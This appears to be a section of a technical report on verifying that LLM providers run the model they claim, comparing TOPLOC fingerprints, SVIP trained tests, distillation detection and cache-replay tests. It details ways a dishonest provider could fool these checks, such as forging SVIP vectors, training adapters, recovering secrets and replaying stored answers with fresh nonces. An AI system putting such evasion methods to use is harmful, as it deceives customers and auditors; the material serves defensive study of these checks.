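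Because it sends a polynomial, the provider doesn't have to list the positions. Suppose the provider had only two values to send, 5 at position 2 and 13 at position 6. The line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points, so the provider can send the coefficients 2 and 1. A verifier that finds its own largest values at positions 2 and 6 puts them into the formula and gets back 5 and 13. If it tries position 3, it gets 7, which is not one of the provider's values. In the same way, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients.

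TOPLOC does this arithmetic with whole numbers modulo a prime, so that each coefficient fits into two bytes. Positions can be as large as 131,072, which is too large for two bytes, so the provider divides them all by a number chosen to give 128 different remainders and uses the remainders as positions. The coefficients take up 256 bytes and the divisor takes up two more. A plain list would need 17 bits for each position and 16 for each value, or 528 bytes.

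The raw hidden states for 32 tokens take up 131,072 × 2 = 262,144 bytes. That is about 1,016 times the 258 bytes of evidence for those tokens, which is the thousandfold reduction that Ong and colleagues report. At about 8 bytes per token, a 500-token answer needs about 4 KB of evidence instead of 4 MB of raw hidden states.

To compare two values, the verifier splits each into an exponent and a mantissa. A BF16 number has the form ±m × 2ᵉ, where the exponent e gives its rough size and the mantissa m lies between 1 and 2 in steps of 1/128. For example, 12 is 1.5 × 2³, and the next larger BF16 number is 12.0625. These two numbers have the same exponent and their mantissas differ by one step, which could easily happen in an honest run. If the exponents differ, usually either the values differ greatly or the position was not on the provider's list. The thresholds still have to allow a few exponent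 mismatches, because 15.9375 and 16 are neighbouring BF16 numbers with different exponents, and because rounding can change which numbers are in the top 128.

### Tests of TOPLOC

Ong and colleagues changed the model, the prompt and the numerical precision, and report that TOPLOC detected every change without flagging any honest run. The honest runs used different GPU types and orders of arithmetic. A changed prompt is detectable even though the fingerprint covers new tokens, because attention mixes information from the prompt into every later hidden state. An error-free test doesn't rule out errors in use. For example, if none of 1,000 honest runs is flagged, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

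Karvonen and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about precision. They report that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds, tuned to work for all models, fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. A threshold loose enough for a model whose honest runs vary widely is too loose for one whose honest runs vary little.

The fingerprint itself contains enough information, however. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with a classifier calibrated for each model, TOPLOC's data revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens. They also measured how many bytes per token it needed to detect an FP8 KV cache within a window of 32 tokens, counting only thresholds with at most 1 percent false positives:

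| AUC | Llama-3.1-8B, both on H200s | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200s | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 54 |

The standard 8 bytes per token are far more than enough when the GPUs match, but they give an AUC of only about 0.95 when the GPUs differ. Activation-DiFR needed fewer bytes in every case, usually about half as many or less. Karvonen and colleagues invented Activation-DiFR, a rival method, but their measurements are more informative about quantization than a claim of perfect accuracy because they show how the result depends on the hardware.

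Prime Intellect has also used TOPLOC on a large scale. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from its own scored answers. Anyone could contribute a computer to generate those answers. Each contributor attached a TOPLOC fingerprint to every answer, and a trusted machine recomputed the activations. The contributors' software computed the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU kept generating, so fingerprinting reduced throughput by about 1 percent.

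Jaghouar and colleagues say that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation, while Karvonen and colleagues report that prefill typically has a three- to fivefold advantage. A large advantage is plausible if the provider decodes for only a few users at a time, but the advantage is probably smaller for a busy service that batches many requests together.

Ong and colleagues also acknowledge that a dishonest customer could abuse the check. The customer could try many prompts to find some whose computation is so sensitive to rounding that an honest provider's fingerprint fails. In a network that withholds payment after a failed check, the customer would get those answers for free. The trainer chose the prompts in INTELLECT-2 and wanted valid answers, so nobody had a reason to try this. An open marketplace would need protection, such as repeating a failed check on prompts the customer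 did not choose.

### SVIP's trained test

TOPLOC's verifier needs to run the claimed model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for users who cannot do that. A platform that connects users with providers prepares the check once for each model and shares it with all its users. Two of the paper's five authors work at Hyperbolic Labs, which runs such a platform.

The platform trains two small networks to perform a proxy task, an extra task that they can do well only with the claimed model's hidden states. In the simplest version, the provider runs the prompt x through the claimed model and takes the last layer's hidden states, h(x). The first network, g, compresses them into a vector z of 1,024 numbers, about 4 KB, which the provider returns with its answer. The user feeds z to the second network, f, which predicts something about the prompt, such as which of 100 common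 tokens it contains. The user can check this prediction directly against the prompt. The prediction should be wrong if the hidden states came from another model or were stored from an unrelated prompt.

A provider can defeat this version without running any language model. It knows the prompt, so it can compute the correct result just as the user does. It then adjusts a random z until f produces that result. Sun and colleagues tested this attack, called direct vector optimisation, with Llama-2-13B as the claimed model. After 100 adjustment steps, the forged vector passed for 99.90 percent of 10,000 prompts.

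SVIP therefore makes the expected result depend on a secret s, a string of 48 bits that the platform gives only to the user. A labelling network turns the prompt and the secret into a list of 128 numbers, y(x, s). The provider receives t(s), an encoded form of the secret, and feeds it to g together with the hidden states. The user accepts the answer if

‖f(z) − y(x, s)‖ < η

The provider can compute a valid z from t(s) and the claimed model's hidden states, but it cannot compute the target y(x, s) without the secret, so it has nothing to optimise towards. Guessing the secret rarely helps, because two secrets gave targets further apart than the acceptance threshold η for at least 99.47 percent of the prompts and pairs of secrets tested.

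### SVIP's error rates and cost

Sun and colleagues set η so that about 5 percent of honest answers would fail. They trained the test on chat conversations and then applied it to similar conversations, to a collection of toxic prompts and to short factual questions from the web. The substitutes were six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. (Sun and colleagues use the error terms the other way round, so that their "false negative" is an honest answer that fails.)

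| Claimed model | False positives, chats | False positives, toxic prompts | False positives, web questions | Highest false negative rate in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.4% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.5% | 15.4% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| OPT-30B | 3.4% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.1% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 6.5% |

On unfamiliar prompts, the false positive rate rose to as much as three times the intended 5 percent. But when Sun and colleagues trained and tested versions on the same kind of prompt, either mathematics or programming problems, both error rates stayed below 2.5 percent.

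The low false negative rates were measured on easy cases. All the substitutes had shorter hidden states than the claimed models, so the researchers stretched those states to the right length with a random matrix. This scrambles the information in them, and a real cheat would choose a better conversion. For Llama-2-13B on chats, the test missed 1.97 percent of completely random hidden states and 1.75 to 2.44 percent of those from substitutes, so it caught substitutes about as often as random noise. The researchers also didn't test quantized copies, whose hidden states have the right length and nearly the right values.

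Sun and colleagues calculate that if both error rates are below 5 percent, combining the results of 30 independent prompts reduces the risk of either kind of wrong verdict to less than one in 100,000. This assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on every request. If the user requires half the answers to pass, a provider could substitute another model on almost half of its requests and still expect to be accepted. A stricter rule could reject honest providers when the prompts are unfamiliar. Substitution on a tenth of requests lowers a 95 percent pass rate to about 86 percent, but an honest Falcon-40B provider passed on only 84 percent of the web questions.

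The check takes very little compute to run. It takes the provider less than 0.002 seconds per prompt and the user less than 0.006. The networks use about 1 GB of GPU memory on the provider's side and 1.4 GB on the user's. Training the proxy task takes 75 to 85 minutes on one GPU, after the platform has run the claimed model on 150,000 prompts to collect its hidden states.

### Renewing the secret

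A provider that serves many prompts under the same secret can train an adapter to make a cheaper model's hidden states pass verification, so the platform replaces each secret after 400 to 600 prompts. But frequent replacement also lets a provider posing as a user collect many secrets s with their encoded forms t(s), and train a network to recover s from t(s). If the network can recover a real user's secret, the provider can compute the target and optimise z directly, as in the version without secrets.

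Sun and colleagues trained such networks and tested them on 1,000 new secrets for each claimed model:

| Pairs collected | Secrets recovered, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% |
| 50,000 | 0 to 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 to 6.4% |
| 200,000 | 12 to 40% |
| 500,000 | 21 to 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 to 92% |

They recommend retraining the whole test after 200,000 secrets, which allows 80 to 120 million prompts at 400 to 600 prompts per secret. This limit is generous to the attacker, who by then can recover up to 40 percent of secrets. Retraining after 50,000 would keep that figure below 3 percent and still allow 20 to 30 million prompts, but would take about an hour of GPU time. The platform also limits how quickly anyone can obtain new secrets, which slows the collection of pairs. The experiment counted only exact recoveries of all 48 bits, so it does not show whether a nearly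 correct secret would pass.

TOPLOC's verifier recomputes the hidden states, and a provider can predict their values only by running the claimed model or approximating it closely, so the method does not rely on a secret.

### Choosing between the two

| | TOPLOC | SVIP |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the evidence covers | Newly generated tokens | The prompt |
| Who needs the weights | Every verifier | The platform, to prepare the test |
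| What must be trained | Nothing | A labelling network and a proxy task for each model, with periodic retraining |
| Data sent | 258 bytes per 32 new tokens | About 4 KB per prompt |
| Provider's extra cost | About 1% of throughput in INTELLECT-2 | Less than 0.002 seconds per prompt |
| Verifier's cost | One prefill pass through the claimed model | Less than 0.006 seconds per prompt |

SVIP sends less data than TOPLOC for answers longer than about 500 tokens and more for shorter ones. The methods differ far more in the computation and memory that verification requires. *TensorCommitments* (2026) objects that TOPLOC's verifier still needs the weights, a full forward pass and a great deal of GPU memory. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, the weights alone take at least 140 GB, whereas SVIP's user can manage with an ordinary graphics card. However, SVIP's user has to trust the platform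 to train the test properly and keep the secrets.

Neither method uses the sampling seed, and SVIP's user does not need the weights. Song therefore overstates what they need by grouping both with methods that work when the verifier has the weights, the full text and the seed. But neither method helps the customer of a closed model. SVIP's platform would need the weights to prepare its test, and a developer that prepared the test for its own service would be checking itself.

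Published comparisons of these methods need some caution because each comes from the inventors of one of them. The TOPLOC paper contains one such comparison. In Sun and colleagues' table, SVIP is the only approach that meets all five of their criteria, but the table compares it with three simple alternatives and not with TOPLOC. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) lists overheads of about 8 percent for TOPLOC and at most 2.1 percent for Liu's own method. By contrast, TOPLOC's reported overhead for INTELLECT-2 was 1 percent.

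### Does TOPLOC check only the prompt?

Singh argues in his account of LOGIC that TOPLOC cannot detect a provider that switches to a cheaper model after the prompt, because it is one of the methods that "only validate the initial context processing".

TOPLOC's documents contradict this. Its fingerprints take up 258 bytes per 32 new tokens, which the model generates only after the prompt ends. The lay summary of *TOPLOC* describes software that records fingerprints as the model generates text, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe commitments to the hidden states "produced during decoding". If the cheaper model supplies both the answer and the fingerprints, the verifier will find different activations and reject the fingerprints. The confusion may arise because the verifier uses prefill, but the text it prefills includes the answer.

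Singh is right that TOPLOC leaves generation open to cheating, because it does not check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider can defeat both TOPLOC and LOGIC by generating tokens with less compute and then running the claimed model's prefill on them. LOGIC is easier to deploy because common serving software already returns log-probabilities, while TOPLOC needs an added component to capture hidden states.

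Prime Intellect had recognised the problem before Singh's article of November 2025. In May, Jaghouar and colleagues described an additional check on the probabilities the claimed model assigns to the returned tokens. In honest answers, most of these probabilities are near 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, for tokens the claimed model would hardly ever choose. Prime Intellect's June announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), stated that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling. It introduced a second version that reproduces the random Gumbel noise used to choose each token, as Token-DiFR also does. The second version can also check a model whose layers are spread over several machines. If an answer fails, the verifier checks the fingerprints machine by machine to find the first faulty one.

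SVIP is prefill-only, meaning it uses only the prompt's hidden states. Sun and colleagues suggest including the answer in future work. A provider can run the prompt through the claimed model, return a genuine vector, and generate the whole answer with a cheaper model. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and the answer 1,000, prefilling a token costs a quarter as much as decoding one, and the substitute costs a tenth as much to run as the claimed model. Cheating against SVIP then costs about 15 percent as much as honest service. Cheating against the original TOPLOC costs about 39 percent as much, because the provider must also run the 1,000 answer tokens through the claimed model.

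Liu calls this kind of cheating a parallel-serve attack and proposes making the provider commit to its evidence before it knows which positions the verifier will inspect. For each position, the evidence is the 32 strongest features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents activations using a few of many thousands of features) extracts from a middle layer. The provider combines these into a Merkle tree, which lets it publish one short value that fixes all the entries and later reveal them individually. In tests on three models with up to 9 billion parameters, this method rejected all 17 substitutes and imitations.

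The commitment prevents a provider from changing its evidence after the verifier's request, but the provider could still produce that evidence with a separate run of the claimed model. Liu found that cheating this way took 97 percent as long as honest service, which would leave almost nothing to gain. That figure comes from one installation, and Liu notes that it doesn't account for parallel hardware or KV cache sharing. A provider that replaced a large model with one a tenth as expensive could save considerably more.

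## Distillation mimicry and the limits of behavioural tests

Most of the substitutes in the tests so far were ready-made models that had not been trained to deceive a verifier. A provider can also train its own substitute by distillation, which teaches a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Many companies do this openly to make cheaper products. It becomes distillation mimicry when a provider sells the student under the teacher's name. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes such an attack, which fine-tunes a weak model to match a stronger model's fingerprint while keeping it useful for ordinary work.

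### What a student can imitate

The simplest target is text. The provider collects the teacher's answers to many prompts and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. If S(y|x) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer y to prompt x, training minimises

−Σ ln S(y|x)

In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) trained students on 4,000 answers, using LoRA to keep training costs low. If the answers averaged 500 tokens and the teacher cost $10 per million tokens, the data would cost $20.

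Log-probabilities give a student model more information per position than text does, just as they give a verifier more. A provider that holds the claimed model's weights can compute the full distribution at every position with one prefill pass over the training text. A provider without the weights gets only the few log-probabilities that an interface returns, if any.

The provider needs the teacher's weights to imitate the teacher's activations. The student's hidden states are usually shorter than the teacher's, so the provider must also train an adapter, a small network that maps the student's states to the teacher's.

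### How many tokens a verifier needs

Let P be the claimed model's distribution for the next token and S the student's. A verifier that knows both can add up, over the returned tokens, the log-likelihood ratio

L = Σ ln(S(y)/P(y))

If the student wrote the text, L rises on average by D per token, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of S from P. If the claimed model wrote it, L falls at about the same rate, provided the two models are close. The verifier flags the provider when L reaches ln(1/δ), which means that the text is 1/δ times as likely under the student, and accepts it when L reaches −ln(1/δ). The probability of either error is then at most about δ, and the average number of tokens needed is

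n ≈ ln(1/δ)/D

For δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is 6.9, so a test that stops as soon as it has enough evidence needs on average about 690 tokens to detect a student with D = 0.01, and about 6,900 for one with D = 0.001. A verifier that fixes the number of tokens in advance needs nearly three times as many, about 1,900 and 19,000, to allow for unlucky samples. If the teacher gives two words a 50% chance each, a student with D = 0.01 gives them 57% and 43%, and one with D = 0.001 gives them about 52% and 48%.

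Usually the verifier does not have the student, so it cannot compute L. If it suspects one of K known models, it can test them all by raising the threshold to ln(K/δ), and testing 1,000 models only doubles the number of tokens needed. But it cannot include a student that the provider trained privately. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat an audit as a composite test, which has to work against a broad class of substitutes.

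Such a test uses a general score, and any single score can miss some differences. Suppose the claimed model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 0.4 each, and the student gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Both words are equally surprising under the claimed model, so the swap doesn't change the expected average surprise, however many tokens the verifier collects. D is 0.025, and a verifier that knew the student's probabilities could detect the swap in about 270 tokens.

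Honest variation can hide a close student, as it can hide quantization. The honest changes Lu and Ni measured produced a divergence of about 0.00025 per token, a quarter of the divergence for a student with D = 0.001.

D also depends on the prompts, because it is an average over the text the verifier collects. A student might have D = 0.001 on everyday chat, which its training covered, and D = 0.1 on a specialised task that its training left out. The verifier would need 6,900 tokens of chat to detect the student, but only 69 tokens of the specialised task. However, the verifier does not know which tasks the provider left out.

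### Students compared with their teachers

Hasan measured how much distillation helps a student escape detection. The teachers were two 3-billion-parameter models, and the students were smaller models from the same families. Hasan trained two kinds of classifier, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to tell from a prompt and one answer whether the teacher or the student had written the answer. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

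| Teacher and student | Classifier | Accuracy before distillation | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 0.5B | DistilBERT | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 0.5B | RoBERTa | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B and 1B | DistilBERT | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B and 1B | RoBERTa | 65.7% | 49.9% |

An accuracy slightly above 50 percent can still be useful if the verifier combines many answers. If a classifier errs equally often in both directions, the verifier needs about 140 answers to reach 1 percent error rates at 59.8 percent accuracy, and about 670 at 54.5 percent. However, Hasan trained the classifiers on answers from the student model being tested, which a real verifier would not have.

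*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, reports a similar effect of pooling. Single answers barely separated 50 distilled models from 50 independent ones, but combining the evidence from 500 test items separated them perfectly. The method relies on training both groups of models for comparison.

Imitation can also fail to carry over to new prompts. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify a model by its preferences among interchangeable tools, such as three calendar programs. With 1,000 queries per model, their test told the two models apart in all 630 pairs formed from 36 models. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to imitate the tool choices of Qwen2.5-7B in 48 test situations. The student passed the test on those 48 (p = 1.00) but failed on 12 it had not seen (p = 0.013). The result comes from one student and the p-value is moderate, but it supports keeping some audit questions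 private. Instructing a cheaper model to behave like the claimed one, without training it, did not work, even with examples of the claimed model's choices.

The hardest substitutes to detect are close derivatives of the claimed model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited services that sell coding agents, which read and edit software. A version of the rank test caught a 6-bit copy of the Devstral model in 8.3 percent of audits with 400 prompts and in 91.7 percent with 1,600. For the closest merged models, whose weights blend the claimed model's with another's, detection never rose above 8.3 percent. A provider would gain little from selling a merged model of the same size, because it is no cheaper to run, but the 6-bit copy saves memory.

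Lu and colleagues also found that some honest changes to settings, such as switching off reasoning, altered an agent's behaviour more than substituting any of three derivatives of the claimed weights did. When they widened the test's tolerance enough to accept those settings, all three derivatives passed too. They therefore list the permitted settings in advance and reject a service only if no single setting explains all the evidence. The provider and customer must agree on this list.

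### Tests of lineage

Researchers have also tried to establish whether a developer trained one model on another's outputs. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They feed both versions text from several candidate teacher models and measure how much more probability the later version assigns to each teacher's text. The teacher whose text shows the largest increase is the most likely source.

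This identified the right teacher from four candidates for each of the 19 students the researchers trained, and from ten candidates for seven publicly released students of DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test on one small student, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But when the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, accuracy on the public students fell to zero.

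Deciding whether the true teacher was among the candidates was harder. The method was right in 83 percent of cases when its threshold came from other students of the same teachers, and in 61 percent when it came from students of other teachers. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates and used a threshold from other teachers, the method wrongly identified a remaining candidate as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

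Other lineage tests use different traces. *Watermark Basins* (2026) detects students of teachers whose text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In one comparison, it caught 96 to 100 percent of each teacher's students. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) compares how mixture-of-experts models route tokens, using stand-in models where the originals are closed, and reports 100 percent accuracy. But further training can hide a model's origins. In *One Token Is Enough*, an Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

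These tests are much more useful to a developer that suspects a competitor of copying its model than to a customer. The method of Rawat and colleagues requires the suspect's probabilities for text the tester chooses, as well as an earlier version of the suspect, and a dishonest provider would supply neither. The genuine teacher would also assign high probability to its own text, so a strong match does not distinguish the teacher from a good student.

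### SVIP's adapter attack

A verifier that receives activations has more to compare, but a provider can train against this check too. SVIP asks for a short vector computed from the prompt's hidden states and a secret. Sun and colleagues tested an attack in which the provider runs only a small model:

1. The provider takes a set of prompts and runs them through the claimed model to obtain the correct vectors for one secret.
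2. It runs the same prompts through the small model, passes the hidden states through an adapter with three layers, and computes vectors from the result.
3. It adjusts the adapter to reduce the distance between the two sets of vectors, going through the prompts five times.
4. For later prompts under that secret, it uses only the small model and the adapter.

The researchers repeated this with 30 secrets, for two claimed models and three substitutes each. They counted SVIP as resistant if fewer than half of the forged vectors passed on new prompts. By that standard, SVIP resisted adapters trained on up to 400 prompts when the claimed model was Llama-2-13B. When the claimed model was Llama-3.1-70B, it resisted adapters trained on up to 800 prompts if the substitute was one of the smaller models and up to 600 if it was larger.

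This is a lenient standard. A user who accepts a provider when half of its answers pass, as in one of Sun and colleagues' examples, would accept a provider with a 50 percent success rate about half the time. Replacing the secret regularly may not stop the attack either. The provider has the claimed model's weights, the network that computes the vectors and the encoded secret, so it can produce correct vectors for any text without waiting for customers' prompts. It could also store the hidden states and reuse them for the next secret. Sun and colleagues trained each adapter on a limited number of prompts under one secret, so their results do not show how well SVIP would resist these methods.

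Liu tested imitation attacks against a check on features extracted from a middle layer. The attacks combined a linear conversion, fitted on 2,000 text samples in one version, with up to 3,000 steps of LoRA training. The most successful attack on Qwen3-1.7B still scored 2.8 times the rejection threshold. It also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 55 percent. A provider that damages its model this much may lose customers even without an audit. Liu does not claim that the check would catch a student model whose weights the provider had fully retrained.

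### Is an indistinguishable student harmless?

Singh argues that if a student's distributions are statistically indistinguishable from the teacher's on the tested inputs, the student is "effectively equivalent in behavior for those contexts". *One Token Is Enough* similarly argues that a provider that can match the claimed model on arbitrary everyday prompts is practically running it.

The argument is sound if D is tiny on the customer's own requests. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the probability that an n-token answer has a given property, such as containing a mistake, differs between the two models by at most √(nD/2). For 500 tokens, that limit is 5 percentage points if D = 0.00001 and 50 points if D = 0.001. Even a verifier that knew the student model would need thousands of tokens to detect it at D = 0.001, so passing an audit of ordinary size is weak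 evidence that whole answers are equally good.

Behavioural evidence is weaker still for inputs outside the audit. If one request in 1,000 is a kind the student handles badly, an audit of 1,000 random requests has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Long contexts are also largely untested. Sun and colleagues cut prompts to 48 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues capped answers at 30.

Safety behaviour may also transfer poorly. When Hasan increased the training set from 500 to 4,000 answers, the average similarity in meaning between the Qwen student's answers and its teacher's rose from 0.834 to 0.862. But their agreement on whether to refuse or answer cautiously rose only from 86.1 to 87.6 percent. A customer that compared only the meaning of typical answers could miss this difference in safety behaviour.

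The customer also paid for particular weights. A company that chose a model for its published safety results cannot assume that they apply to an untested student. If the student is as good as its teacher for most purposes, the provider can sell it under a separate name and let customers decide what it is worth.

### Why a commitment to the weights helps

The more closely a student model imitates its teacher, the more evidence a behavioural test needs to tell them apart, and a perfect imitation would pass any such test. A commitment to a hash of the weights avoids this problem because student and teacher have different hashes even if they answer every prompt alike. Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weight model from the published files. The developer of a closed model can publish a commitment when it releases the model, and safety testers can record which commitment their results apply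 to.

If the provider also proves that an answer came from the committed weights, the verifier can rule out a distilled student model from that answer alone, however well the provider trained the student.

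## Cached answers and proof of freshness

A proof that an answer came from the right weights does not show when the provider computed it. A provider could run the claimed model once, store the answer, and sell it again to everyone who asks the same question. A verifier must distinguish this kind of replay from legitimate caching.

### What a server can store

Prefix caching reuses only the keys and values computed for an opening that prompts share, and the server still generates a new answer. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this preserves the model's behaviour because each token attends only to earlier ones. Providers often pass some of the savings on to customers. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), OpenAI charges 90 percent less for cached input to its GPT-5 models, and Google offers the same discount on recent Gemini models.

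An exact answer cache stores the finished text and returns it whenever an identical request arrives. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (Norgren, 2026) describes one for software agents that retry or repeat a request. It holds 1,024 answers and returns them without any GPU work. A provider that discloses such a cache does nothing wrong, but returning a stored answer is a form of cheating when the customer has paid for a new one.

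A semantic cache also returns stored answers to requests that are similar to earlier ones but not identical. As *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes, the server turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and looks for a stored prompt with a close embedding. But similar prompts can need different answers, such as requests for hotels under €100 and under €200. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) warns about such differences in constraints and instructions. An attacker can also plant a harmful answer for later users by sending a prompt whose embedding is close to those of their prompts. *LaCache* (2026) counters this by generating the first few tokens of a new answer and comparing them with the stored one. This blocks nearly all the attacks tested and keeps over 90 percent of the cache's legitimate benefit, but customers still receive stored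 answers.

### The repeat test

When sampling is random, a client can look for an answer cache by sending the same prompt twice. If P(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent runs agree with probability Σ P(y)². The collision entropy is this probability expressed in bits:

H₂ = −log₂ Σ P(y)²

A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 82 and 18 percent has a collision entropy of about 0.5 bits, and two runs agree on it about 71 percent of the time. If each token of a 200-token answer carries 0.5 bits, whatever came before it, two honest runs give the same answer with probability

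(2^−0.5)^200 = 2^−100 ≈ 8 × 10^−31

A single exact repeat is then overwhelming evidence that the second answer was not an independent draw.

Short answers reveal much less about caching. In Bruckner's survey of one-word answers, the most common answer to a typical question took 71 percent of the draws, so two honest runs would agree at least half the time. In 2,040 combinations of model and question, every draw at temperature 1 gave the same word. *One Token Is Enough* therefore also considers response times. Only 14 of those combinations had a median response time below half the model's usual time, and none was nearly instant, so the survey found no sign of answer caching. A client can test for caching better by requesting a long, open-ended text such as a story.

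Looking for repeated outputs does not reveal caching at temperature 0, because an honest server should also give the same output each time. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a test of 14 commercial deployments. Each received 70 prompts five times in one day, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them. The eight deployments that rejected temperature 0 gave varying outputs for every prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted it, gave five identical outputs for 39 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface and for 68 through Amazon Bedrock. Suzuki's own server, whose kernels give the same result however requests are batched, gave identical outputs for each prompt across all 700 requests over two days.

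A prompt-dependent seed can also make repeated answers identical at higher temperatures. Norgren's engine computes the seed from a hash of the prompt, so identical prompts should produce identical answers even if the server generates each one afresh. If the service accepts seeds, a client can rule this out by sending a different seed with each repeat.

The test also fails if the provider reuses answers only across clients, because each client still gets new answers to its own repeated prompts. To detect this, an auditor needs several accounts. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of four requests from two accounts to detect shared prefix caches. One account sends a new random prompt, a second account sends the same prompt, the first repeats it, and the second sends an unrelated one. If the accounts share a cache, the service reports cached tokens only for the second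 and third requests. The researchers found sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model labels they tested. An auditor could use the same sequence to look for a shared answer cache, comparing answers instead of token counts.

A provider could make repeats rarer by storing m answers to a popular prompt and returning one at random. An auditor who collects k answers from different accounts then sees at least one repeat with probability of about

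1 − e^(−k(k−1)/2m)

If a provider stores 1,000 answers to a question and returns one at random each time, a tester who sends the question 38 times has an even chance of seeing a repeated answer, and one who sends it 100 times has a 99 percent chance. Storing that many answers saves the provider money only if many more than 1,000 clients ask the question.

### Timing

An answer cache skips decode as well as prefill. If a model generates 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, while a stored copy could arrive in a fraction of a second. Published timing studies measure prefix caching, which saves much less time.

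In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers with prompts of 5,000 random letters. They collected 250 response times for prompts they had tried to place in the cache and 250 for new ones, then compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. But they found no difference at DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's token counts showed that the cache was working. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results.

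Fahey ran a similar test in late 2025, with 4,096-token prompts and 250 pairs of requests per service. These are the average times to the first token when a single account used each service directly:

| Service | New prompt | Cached prefix | Timing test found a difference | Service reported cached tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 0.445 s | 0.403 s | Yes | No |
| Groq | 0.460 s | 0.766 s | Yes | Yes |
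| OpenAI | 0.825 s | 0.784 s | No | Yes |

Groq's cached requests were slower than its new ones, so a verifier cannot assume that a fast response came from a cache or that a slow one did not. The timing difference between cached and new requests depends on how much work the cache saves, according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), and *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the difference shrinks on faster GPUs.

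Gu and colleagues suggest delaying cached responses to protect users' privacy, and point out that the provider would still save GPU time. A cheating provider could also use delays to hide a cache, by sending stored answers at the model's normal speed. Timing can therefore expose a careless replay, but it cannot prove that an answer is fresh.

### Replaying evidence

A provider that has to supply activations can store those too. Sun and colleagues explain in their SVIP paper that if the verifier uses a classifier trained to recognise the claimed model's hidden states, the provider can save genuine hidden states from an unrelated request and attach them to answers from a smaller model. The classifier accepts them because they came from the claimed model. SVIP avoids this by tying the expected result to the prompt and a secret.

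In TOPLOC and the DiFR methods, the verifier recomputes the evidence from the customer's own prompt and answer, so hidden states from another request fail to match. A match shows that the evidence belongs to this text, but not that it was newly computed. If the provider has stored an answer to the same prompt along with its fingerprint, TOPLOC will accept both because they are genuine.

### Nonces and unforeseeable seeds

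A nonce is a random number that a client uses only once. In FlashProve-Next, Song's proof system for closed models, the client sends a nonce of at least 128 bits with each request, and the provider's proof covers the nonce, the request and the answer. An old proof fails because it contains an old nonce.

A nonce shows that evidence is fresh only if the verifier compares the nonce it issued with the one in the signed evidence. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports that Veraison, software that checks signed evidence from machines, skipped this comparison for evidence from TPMs, a type of security chip. Veraison issued a nonce and repeated it in its report, but old evidence could still pass. *AEX* (2026), a design for signed statements about API requests and responses, recommends nonces and says they can help detect replay when combined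 with a time limit, but its signatures do not prove which model ran.

A nonce bound into a commitment proves that the provider made the commitment after receiving the request. The committed data can still be old, because the provider can take a stored answer and its activations, add the new nonce and hash everything again. The nonce can prove that the answer itself is new only if it affects the computation.

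A client can detect cached answers by revealing the sampling seed only when it sends the prompt, because the provider then cannot know in advance which tokens the random noise will favour. Karvonen and colleagues measured a 24 percent mismatch rate for a wrong seed on Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, a stored answer of 200 tokens would have about 48 mismatches, compared with about two for an honest answer. The seed gives no protection at temperature 0 and little for very short answers.

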